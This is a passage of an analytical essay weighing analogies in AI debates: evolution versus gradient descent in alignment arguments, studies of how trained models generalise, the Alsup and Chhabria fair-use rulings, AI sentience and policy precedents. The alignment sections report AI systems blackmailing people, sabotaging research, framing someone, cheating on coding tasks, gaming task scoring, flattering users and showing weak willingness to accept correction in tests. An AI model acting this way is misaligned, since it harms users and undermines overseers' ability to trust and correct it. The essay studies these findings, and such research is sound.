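Some critics dispute the analogy's account of evolution. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an evolutionary success, with a population more than 10,000 times what one would expect of a typical great ape. By that measure, selection succeeded even though it gave humans odd desires.

Commenters on that essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, not genes that increase in total number. They imagined a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours but slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene would spread even if the species shrank as a result. By this relative standard, people who could raise eight children and choose to have two aren't doing what selection favoured.

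*The Evolution Argument Sucks* mostly agrees with the optimists here. It argues that most people want a future with many people like themselves, and that a species obsessed with reproduction might never have built the industrial civilisation that let the human population grow so much.

This dispute makes little difference to the claim that a mismatch can occur. Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would, so people's desires clearly differ from what selection favoured, however well the species has done. The population figures matter much more to the claim that a mismatch would be fatal, because human desires have so far been compatible with a huge number of human genes. Soares expects this to change as people gain more options, for instance if they could move their minds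 off biology altogether. He may be right, but his prediction can't serve as historical evidence that a mismatch is fatal.

A subtler objection is that the mismatch depends on how we describe what selection was selecting for. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, though we could also say they breed them for fitness, since the cows that give the most milk are the fittest on a farm. *The Standard Analogy* suggests that if we describe nature as we describe the farmer, selection favoured people who mated, hunted, made allies and avoided disease. People want most of those things, so on this description they want roughly what selection favoured. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* adds that AI developers can keep their criterion constant, for example by always selecting a classifier for labelling pictures the way they want. To the extent that the analogy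 holds, this should make AI systems more likely to do what developers selected them for.

This objection weakens the slogan "you don't get what you train for", the title of the book's fourth chapter, but it doesn't answer the sucralose example. Even if selection favoured eating sweet food, the benefit came from the calories, while the desire that evolved was for the taste.

### The genome and the parameters

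The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much.

The bigger difference is that gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the finished network, whereas natural selection adjusts only the genome. The genome then guides the growth of a brain that has far more connections than the genome could specify one by one. Nothing an animal learns during its life is recorded in its genome.

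Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this their main theoretical objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. In their view, gradient descent resembles training a network directly, while evolution resembles training a method that then trains a network. If someone designs only the method, it's no surprise that the resulting network has quirks that we wouldn't predict from the designer's objective. They argue that such quirks tell us little about a network whose objective and data we chose.

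*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that no genome could reliably make adults want something as abstract as spreading their genes, whatever environment they grew up in. Since selection could not have succeeded, its failure is extremely weak evidence that developers will fail at a different task. The matching failure in AI would be to choose a network's layout and a few training settings and then find that the network didn't turn out kind, but nobody is trying to produce kindness that way.

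The strength of these objections depends partly on how much of human psychology is learned within a lifetime, which is unsettled. In his answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question CuriousApe11 posted in 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. But he noted that another school, including Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime less weight, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that school. If genes build in many specific drives, selection has influenced motives more directly than Barnett and colleagues allow, and the comparison is somewhat better, though selection would still be limited to the 750 megabytes of the genome.

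### Pope on learning within a lifetime

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly disputes a forecast about speed. Human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then rapidly within a few thousand. Some writers expect AI abilities to jump in the same way, and expect the methods that kept earlier systems well behaved to fail when they do. They call this the sharp left turn.

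Pope attributes the human jump to culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most animals, everything the brain learned is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't delete a model after each adjustment, so AI systems have no comparable loss of learning to overcome. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but says this would be a different process with different risks.

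He applies the same reasoning to human desires. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own experiences and rewards, and nobody alive today grew up on the savannah. Ancient and modern people are therefore two separate training runs on different data, and we would expect their results to differ. Those differences don't show what one trained system does when its surroundings change, so they don't support the usual story, in which evolution trained people on the savannah and they misbehaved once released into the modern world.

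This is a strong objection to using contraception as an example of a trained system in new conditions, but it is weaker against the example of sugar. Modern children have never lived on the savannah either, yet they like sweets because the genome carries that taste from one training run to the next. Pope can reply that the genome supplies the reward and the child learns to pursue it. That seems right, but the reward stopped tracking nutrition when the food supply changed, and AI developers also have to choose rewards that will suit conditions they haven't seen.

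Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind an outcome, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, we should not cite the outcome at all, even as an illustration. His example is a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this because they don't use landmines.

Requiring a shared mechanism is sound when an analogy is used to forecast, but too strict when it is only an illustration. The danger with an illustration is that readers will assume natural selection and AI training work the same way.

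### What developers choose

Natural selection gives very sparse feedback, since an organism either leaves descendants or doesn't, but developers can correct a model on billions of individual answers. *The Standard Analogy* argues that such dense feedback leaves much less room for strange drives. Developers can also inspect the results, change the data and start again.

Developers can reward only what they can measure, and the measure may be poor. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that flatter their users, even users who are losing touch with reality, and compare the flattery to a squirrel's drive to hoard. By their own account, though, training often rewarded flattery. In that case the models learned what training rewarded, and the mistake was in the reward. The example of contraception is meant to show that a process can reward one thing and produce a desire for another. Both problems can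 cause harm, but developers can fix the first by rewarding better behaviour, while the second might remain even with a perfect reward.

The book's online appendix lists AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler, and presents this behavior as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues also object to this evidence. Humans do all of these things, they point out, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but the behavior still doesn't match what the developers intended, even if it looks human.

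They also compare suspicion of a friendly chatbot to suspicion of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be poisoned, but that is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. This comparison is flawed because we know from long experience that co-workers, whose brains and upbringings resemble our own, rarely poison anyone. We have to build that kind of record for AI systems through observation and tests.

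### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the differences. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, they cite the 750-megabyte figure themselves and explain that gradient descent can learn far more from a thousand batches of text than selection can in a thousand generations. They argue that this difference makes things worse.

Their example is friendship. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. With only a few genes available, the simplest way for natural selection to produce a creature that seemed like a good friend was to produce one that was. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without friendship. They add that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

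*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar argument about empathy. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe may wince. One guess is that early humans predicted each other by using their own brains as a model, and so felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI system has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch. *Human Values Are Contingent* also warns against "generic biological analogies". It says that even in early 2023 it would have been a stretch to claim that language models had reached the insect or the lizard stage, because "gradient descent is that different from natural selection."

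If we apply the removal test to this reply, two points remain. Producing friendly text doesn't require friendly motives, and many different inner workings could produce the same text. These points justify caution about taking a chatbot's manner as proof of its motives, but they don't show that bad motives are likely.

The rest of the reply uses evolution as evidence about where kindness came from, then argues that AI training lacks that cause. This argument doesn't need evolution and training to be alike, but it does need the account of kindness to be correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares present that account as a guess. Even a correct account would show only that AI training can't produce kindness the way evolution did. Yudkowsky and Soares remark elsewhere that a robot arm works perfectly well without blood, because engineers found a different design for the same job. Likewise, a system could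 be reliably considerate without the history that made people so, especially if its developers deliberately reward consideration.

The reply also creates a difficulty for the original argument. If a small genome explains why humans acquired real friendship, it may also explain why they acquired crude tastes like the one for sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares then need a reason to expect crude proxies from a process that isn't limited by a small genome. They offer one in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, which says that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. Evolution is one case of that general claim. But on the same page they say that the role people play in AI development is "that of natural selection", which uses the analogy as a reason for the conclusion and not merely as an illustration.

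So the reply supports the view that humanlike values won't appear by default, but not the claim that developers who deliberately train for good values will almost certainly fail.

### Dog breeding and human learning

Critics of the comparison have proposed two replacements. One is selective breeding, which also came up in the dispute over Cotra's chimpanzee. Like AI developers, breeders look at the results before continuing, and their success with dogs suggests that training for friendliness mostly works.

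Breeding has also gone wrong when the selected trait appeared along with something nobody had checked for. *The Standard Analogy* mentions an experiment that selected insects for small populations. The insects ate more of each other's larvae instead of restraining their breeding, as one might have hoped. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Dogs bred for flat faces often struggle to breathe.

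Defenders of the book add that breeders start with a familiar animal. A dog can differ only so much from a wolf, whereas a network might pass its tests in ways that no animal could. Critics answer that gradient descent is also far more precise than breeding, since nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English.

The other replacement for the natural selection analogy is learning within a human life. Both the brain and gradient descent adjust the connections that produce behaviour, and both learn partly by prediction and partly from reward. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison reverses the book's slogan to "You do get what you train for." They argue that if you raise someone in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest, you can reliably predict that the person will condemn it too.

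The history behind the essay's example is messier than the essay suggests. The medieval church condemned lending at interest for centuries, and merchants raised on that teaching disguised interest as a fee for exchanging currencies. They may have sincerely believed the teaching and still found a way around it, which is one of the outcomes people fear from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that the effects of an upbringing depend on the brain it acts on, and that another species would react differently to the same upbringing.

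Pope prefers human learning to evolution as a comparison, but he says in a footnote that he doesn't find the comparison to human learning especially informative, only better than a very low standard.

| Source | What it matches | What it misses | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A process keeps whatever inner workings succeed | Acts only on a small genome, and nobody chooses the target | Desires that separate from the target in new conditions |
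| Dog breeding | People choose what to reward and can check the results | Acts only on a small genome, and begins with a social animal | Roughly the intended behaviour, with side effects on traits nobody checked |
| Human learning | Changes the connections that produce behaviour, using prediction and reward | Begins with an evolved brain whose basic rewards parents can't replace | Values close to those of the upbringing |

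### How trained models generalise

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested how training in one setting affects behaviour in another. Pope had predicted that training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances.

The best-known result against a simple reading of that rule comes from Betley and colleagues. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) recounts that they trained models on code with security holes, and the models began to give malevolent answers to questions unrelated to code. Other groups have found this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in many models of different families and sizes. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Human learning is a poor guide here, since a programmer who takes a job writing careless code doesn't usually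 start giving malicious advice.

But a surprising result may still be predictable. The book says that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was uneven across questions, and that activity inside the models before the narrow training could predict their scores on particular questions afterwards. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, which measures how training on one value changes a model's adherence to others and tries to forecast those changes.

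Good behaviour learned in some situations can carry over to others too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computing. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on code.

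Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training for good behaviour produces random desires. They fit the analogies with breeding and human learning better, though the declines are a reason to check for side effects.

The content of the training matters a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a known fault in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4: in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They tried several kinds of extra training data, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

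| Extra training | Rate of misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| A similar amount, with the model also explaining its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour made little difference, as the cases of squirrels and sucralose might suggest. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. Examples of the model advising a person who faced a dilemma were very unlike the tests, in which the model faced the dilemma itself, yet a small number of them worked as well as 28 times as much closely matched data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the closely matched kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much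 more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had a model read documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about admirable AI systems. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes how its researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. The two models differed as expected on questions close to the documents. In realistic tasks, where the models acted on their own, the difference disappeared, and on some tests the model that had read about bad behaviour did better. The researchers had no good explanation for these results.

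Reading can still change what a model learns from its later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents, then gave both the same examples of preferences to imitate. One model's documents attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the first model then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. As with the sequence 2, 4, 8, the same examples fitted two rules, and the developers influenced which rule each model learned through the documents they gave it. The same method reduced one model's average rate of misconduct in tests from 54% to 7%.

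Training a model on rules without reasons can make its behavior worse. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models that had learned rules of conduct took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples, compared with 2.4% for the model they started from. A model whose training connected the rules to values did so in 3.7% of samples, which was not clearly different from the original. Yet all three trained models answered at most 1.4% of a set of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The two rule-trained models had learned to refuse harmful requests but had become more likely to take harmful actions themselves. This result is closer to the example of the hens than to those of the squirrels or the schoolchildren.

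*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to game the scoring of their tasks clearly misbehaved more on other tests, while models that never learned to cheat did not. This spread largely vanished if the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable. The meaning of an action can also matter in human learning, since bluffing at poker doesn't make people dishonest at work. But the comparison fails for other models, which learned from documents that the cheating was acceptable and defended that idea even in debates, because this did not prevent the spread. *Inoculation Adapters* also notes evidence that changing the instructions can leave misconduct hidden until a similar prompt brings it out.

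### What is left for the analogies

None of the three analogies would have let anyone predict these results in detail. Natural selection suggests that success in training can hide a problem, but not that reasons would work better than examples. Breeding gives us grounds to expect side effects, but not to predict which ones. Human learning helps explain why explanations are useful, but it is misleading about insecure code. For systems like today's, a forecaster who has the experimental results gains little by arguing over which analogy is best.

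The analogy with evolution still raises the question of whether a gap between what developers intended and what a model learned would become obvious only once the model was more powerful, and the experiments can't settle it. People liked sugar long before they could make sucralose, and the gap between taste and nutrition became obvious only when their powers grew. No experiment so far has put a trained model in a position where it could overpower its developers. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action, and their methods may not keep working as models become more capable.

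Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a trend by scoring successive OpenAI models on the traits they wanted, and found steady improvement from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This is evidence against the expectation that good behaviour breaks down as models become more capable, although OpenAI was also changing its training at the same time. Recent models remained relatively weak on some traits, including willingness to accept correction, which matters most if the rest of the training has gone wrong.

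## Student reading and AI training in copyright law

Comparing a company that trains a model on novels to a student who reads them is a way to argue that the law should give both the same freedom. This parity argument makes no prediction about AI, so no experiment could show whether its conclusion is right. Experiments can, however, test whether trained models behave as a comparison with evolution or dog breeding suggests.

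### Govier on analogies that work by consistency

The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier distinguishes inductive analogies, which people use to predict something about the target, from *a priori* analogies, which they use to argue that we should be consistent. Only inductive analogies need a real source. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless the two stay connected for nine months. She expected readers to agree that they may disconnect themselves, and argued that a fetus's right to life would not by itself make abortion wrong. The violinist case is invented, but this doesn't weaken her argument.

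Govier also disagrees with logicians who treat such arguments as deductions from an unstated general rule. Many readers feel sure that they may disconnect themselves from the violinist, but few could state a rule about letting people die that they would accept in every case. When we are surer of our verdict on the source case than of any rule, we can't simply replace that case with a rule.

Someone can reject a parity argument by denying the verdict on the source case or by naming a relevant difference between the cases. They can also accept that the cases are alike and change their mind about the source case. For example, a reader might decide that it would be wrong to leave the violinist to die.

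In a parity argument, a difference is relevant if it matters under the rule people are applying, even if it doesn't change what is likely to happen. A car's colour doesn't affect a speeding fine, but it matters whether the car is an ambulance on its way to an accident. We know this from traffic laws and their purpose, without any statistics on ambulances.

### The four factors of fair use

US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, but it allows *fair use* without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

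1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the work, since novels get more protection than computer code
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Under the first factor, judges mainly ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning it has a further purpose or a character different from the original's. The Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important.

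### Alsup and the schoolchildren

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the training was fair use. He compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer" and wrote that they had trained on books to create something different, not to replace them, according to IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025).

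He used a similar comparison under the fourth factor, where the authors had complained that the models would produce works that compete with theirs. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". His argument has five steps:

1. Teaching children to write well leads to works that compete with existing books.
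2. Copyright law does not count that competition as harm.
3. Training a model on books also leads to competing works.
4. The two cases do not differ in any way that matters under copyright law.
5. So copyright law should not count competition from the model's works as harm either.

### Chhabria's objection

Two days later, the same court decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria called Alsup's analogy "inapt". He accepted that schoolchildren may learn from books, but rejected the fourth step. He wrote that one person with an AI product could produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that writing them would otherwise take.

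This difference matters because, in Chhabria's view, copyright protects authors' income so that people will keep writing. He thought large numbers of machine-written biographies might not hurt Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon B. Johnson, but would hurt lesser-known biographies. Likewise, AI-generated novels probably wouldn't take many sales from Agatha Christie, but they could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

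A defender of Alsup could reply that the number of competing works is irrelevant, because if one new novel that copies nothing does no harm that copyright law recognises, neither do a million. But Chhabria treats the harm from each competing work as small, not zero. Courts can usually ignore it because they are comparing one original with one later work.

Suppose each new romance novel takes one in a hundred thousand of an existing novel's remaining sales. If thirty schoolchildren grow up to write one each, the existing novel loses about 0.03% of its sales. If people use a model to produce fifty thousand, the loss is about 39%. Alsup would count neither loss, while Chhabria could find the second decisive. The judges therefore disagree about what the fourth factor measures, and comparing models with schoolchildren can't settle that.

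### What the failure of the analogy changed

If the analogy fails, Alsup loses his main reason for dismissing harm from competing works. But its failure doesn't show that copyright law should recognise such harm, let alone that any author has suffered it. Chhabria argued separately that the law should recognise it. He reasoned that if someone buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the model's novel has replaced the person's, even though it copied none of its sentences.

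But the authors had hardly raised this issue and had no evidence that Llama would reduce sales of their books. They relied mainly on two other arguments, which Chhabria rejected. They said Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but neither side's expert had got it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria answered that anyone who copies a work could have paid for a licence, so counting the lost fee as harm would make the fourth factor favour the author in every case.

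Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors' expert briefly mentioned reports that AI-generated books were flooding Amazon. Nobody had shown that Llama could write such books, or that people who wanted Silverman's memoir would buy one of them instead. The authors would also have had to compare Llama with a version trained without copyrighted books, because that version's books might flood the market too.

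So Meta won. Rejecting the analogy changed the claim from "harm from competing works never counts" to "it counts if there is evidence of it". This made no difference to the thirteen authors, but it could make a large difference to others. Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to win often, and companies then to pay for licences and carry on training.

Law professors supporting the authors also argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta had used the books for the same purpose as any reader and its use was not transformative. Chhabria rejected this argument too. He wrote that a model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. He added that Meta had built a tool that anyone can use to write, which could multiply creative work far more than teaching individual people does. The scale of Llama's output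 therefore helped Meta under the first factor, which concerns the purpose of the copying. It could still count against Meta, without contradiction, under the fourth, which concerns lost sales.

### What is left of Alsup's ruling

Most of Alsup's ruling would stand without the comparison. Chhabria also found training highly transformative, though he denied that models read as people do. He pointed out that people read novels for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate text and do many other tasks.

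Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that Alsup also found, under the fourth factor, that the training had not put exact copies or infringing imitations of the authors' books before the public. He concluded that it would not displace demand for copies of those books. This finding doesn't depend on the comparison with schoolchildren, but it concerns only copies and close imitations, so it doesn't show that a new romance novel would leave sales of older ones unchanged.

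To dismiss that kind of competition, Alsup would have to rely on a general view that copyright does not protect authors from competitors. That view has some support in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), where an appeals court let Accolade copy Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console, even though those games competed with Sega's own. Meta cited this case, but Chhabria found an important difference, which was that Accolade had used only the functional parts of the code, while language models write better because they have trained on other people's creative writing. Without the comparison to schoolchildren, Alsup's conclusion about competing works is still arguable, but much less secure.

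Alsup's ruling on how Anthropic acquired its books doesn't depend on the comparison either. He allowed the company to buy printed books, scan them and destroy the originals, but not to build a permanent library of pirated copies. He accepted the scans because each one replaced a copy the company had paid for. The result happens to fit the comparison well, since wanting to learn doesn't entitle a student to steal a textbook. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books.

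### The Copyright Office's two objections

The US Copyright Office had already criticised the comparison in an early version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025. It was responding to the argument that AI training is inherently transformative because it is like human learning. The Office's views do not bind judges, and it had not issued a final version by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

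The Office first objects that this argument misdescribes the analogy's source. Fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student who copied every book in the library for personal education could not rely on fair use, and would have to borrow or buy the books. A company can't use a comparison with human learning to claim a freedom that human learners don't have.

The second objection is that, although people may learn freely from books they obtained lawfully, machines differ from people in ways that matter to the law. People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories. Training a generative model involves perfect copies, and the resulting model can create "at superhuman speed and scale". The Office quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that such training goes beyond the human limitations that underlie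 the structure of authors' exclusive rights.

A company that buys its books can answer the first objection by comparing itself with a student who does the same, but the second objection still applies to it.

Despite these two objections, the Copyright Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative. It contrasted copies of *The Big Sleep* in various languages with a model that can translate emails and correct grammar. But it also considered a developer who further trains an image model on a popular animated series so that users can generate the characters. It doubted that this use would be transformative unless the developer was commenting on the series or parodying it. Rejecting the comparison with students therefore narrowed the conclusion from "always" to "often", and the Office did not mention students in its reasons for "often".

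### The best case for the comparison

A defender can accept the first objection and compare the company with a student who has bought the books. Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas, facts or style. The student may therefore learn from a novel how to build suspense and keep using that skill without paying the novelist again, even if this takes readers away from the novelist. If a company has paid for its copies and its model does not reproduce them, the defender can ask why it should owe more.

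The obvious objection to the analogy is that the student doesn't need fair use, because reading a book makes no copy of it, while a company has to copy books to train a model. The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey have a good reply in *Fair Learning* (2021). They argue that people, like machines, often copy expression only to learn the ideas in it, and that such copying is frequently fair. Accolade copied Sega's code for a similar reason. Since a computer can't process a text without copying it, the defender can say that the purpose of the copies and whether they do harm matter more than the copying itself.

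The worry about perfect copies also has a partial answer. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in *Copyright, AI Training, and Innovation* that nobody can view a book by inspecting a model's parameters. It compares training to reading many books to learn about grammar, plot and style. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set contains about 80,000 gigabytes of images. The model can't hold all of those images, but image models can hold some of their training data. When somebody typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz", one image model returned a near-copy of a portrait it was trained on. Finding out whether a particular model remembers too much requires testing that model.

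That leaves only the difference in scale, and whether it defeats the comparison depends on why the law lets people learn for free. One possible reason is that nobody should own an idea or a style, which applies to machines' learning as much as to people's. Another is that people read slowly and write few books, so free learning has never threatened authors' incomes very much. Brauneis's point about human limitations suggests this second reason, which protects a fast machine much less. Both reasons are plausible, and courts didn't have to choose between them while only people could learn to write from books.

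The following table sorts the differences by whether they matter under fair use.

| Difference between student and company | Does it matter? |
|---|---|
| Reading makes no copy, but training does | Yes, because the company needs an excuse for copying, though it may have one |
| The student bought the books, but the company used pirated copies | Yes for Alsup. Chhabria thought it could matter but found no evidence that it did in Meta's case |
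| People remember imperfectly, but computers can store exact copies | Mainly if the model can reproduce protected passages |
| A model can write far more than any student | Yes, if lawful competition counts as market harm |
| Brains are made of cells, and models of numbers | Not by itself |

In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, calls Alsup's analogy absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise works. That is too harsh, because memorisation is a problem for only some models, and speed and scale matter only on a disputed view of the fourth fair use factor.

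### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross, a legal research company, had built a system that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The system's training materials drew on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

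Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute appeared to concern the future of AI but was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Jacobs, 2026, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*). Ross had used the headnotes to build a product that did the same job as Westlaw. The court thought training an AI program in the process made the use "minimally transformative at best".

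The reasoning Jacobs quotes doesn't rely on a comparison with human learning. The phrase "ordinary copyright case" suggests a different parity argument, in which the law treats copying to build a competing product the same way whether or not the product uses AI.

Still, the outcome is hard to reconcile with treating training exactly like reading. A lawyer who read Westlaw's headnotes for years and then used that knowledge to answer clients' questions would not infringe copyright, even if this took business from Westlaw. Ross's system also learned from headnotes and answered lawyers' questions, but Ross lost. A defender who says the comparison fits general-purpose models such as Claude better than a system that performs one competing task would have to explain why competition matters for machines and not for people, since the lawyer performs that task too.

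The ruling has clear limits. Ross's system found existing passages and did not write new text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the reach of its reasoning almost immediately. Federal courts in California, where Alsup and Chhabria ruled, do not have to follow the Third Circuit. They might also find that a chatbot with thousands of uses is much more transformative than a substitute for Westlaw.

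Rightsholders and their critics both think the case matters beyond legal research. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the copyright owners' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

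### Animals and AI systems that might have feelings

Moral arguments about AI can have the same form. Many people think we should take care not to hurt animals that may be *sentient*, or able to have feelings such as pain. In 2022, Britain included octopuses, crabs and lobsters in a law on how government policy affects animals' welfare, although nobody has proved that crabs feel anything. The argument is that if we should be careful with crabs because they may be sentient, we should be careful with AI systems that may be sentient for the same reason.

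A critic can accept the rule about crabs and ask whether the uncertainty is similar. Part of the case for crabs comes from their behaviour. In one experiment, hermit crabs given small electric shocks were less likely to abandon shells of a kind they preferred. This suggests that they were weighing the shock against something they wanted, not just reacting by reflex. Nobody had taught the crabs how an animal in pain should behave.

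Language models, unlike crabs, have trained on a vast number of human descriptions of pain, so a model could produce a convincing account of its own suffering whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. The argument depends on this difference, because it makes what a chatbot says about its feelings much weaker evidence than a crab's behaviour.

The gaming problem removes one reason for thinking that AI systems might have feelings, but it doesn't show that they have none, and other reasons could replace it. For example, researchers might find that a system's internal workings resemble whatever produces pain in animals, in a way that imitating human writing wouldn't explain. Someone who thinks we should be careful with crabs would then need another relevant difference to justify ignoring the AI system.

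## Nuclear weapons, biology and electricity as precedents for AI policy

Someone who says that AI needs an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants is relying on a *policy precedent*, an earlier case in which a measure succeeded, as a reason to expect it to succeed again. This person is predicting that the agency would work, whereas someone who says that we should be as careful with AI systems as with crabs is only asking for consistency.

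In 1965, officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued about whether Vietnam was more like Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler, or Korea, where the United States had fought a long and costly war. According to an essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation, both comparisons were misleading. People can invoke a precedent for AI in a phrase as short as "an FDA for AI", which suggests that officials should approve AI systems, just as the US Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell. "An MPAA for AI" suggests self-regulation, because the MPAA is the film industry's own association and rates films. Both phrases suggest a way to regulate AI without giving a reason to expect good results from it.

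Two dangers can be similar and still need different remedies. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Influenza also spreads from person to person and has killed tens of millions, but nobody expects to eradicate it the same way. The smallpox campaign succeeded because one vaccination protected people for years, the rash made cases easy to find, and the virus lived only in humans. Influenza changes quickly, many infected people have no obvious symptoms, and wild birds carry it. The death toll is a reason to act against both diseases, but not evidence that the same measures will work.

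A complete argument from a policy precedent therefore has four steps:

1. The measure succeeded in the source.
2. It succeeded because certain conditions held there.
3. Those conditions also hold for AI.
4. So the measure would probably succeed for AI.

Speakers often give the first step, add that AI is just as dangerous, and go straight to the fourth.

### Maas's collection of analogies

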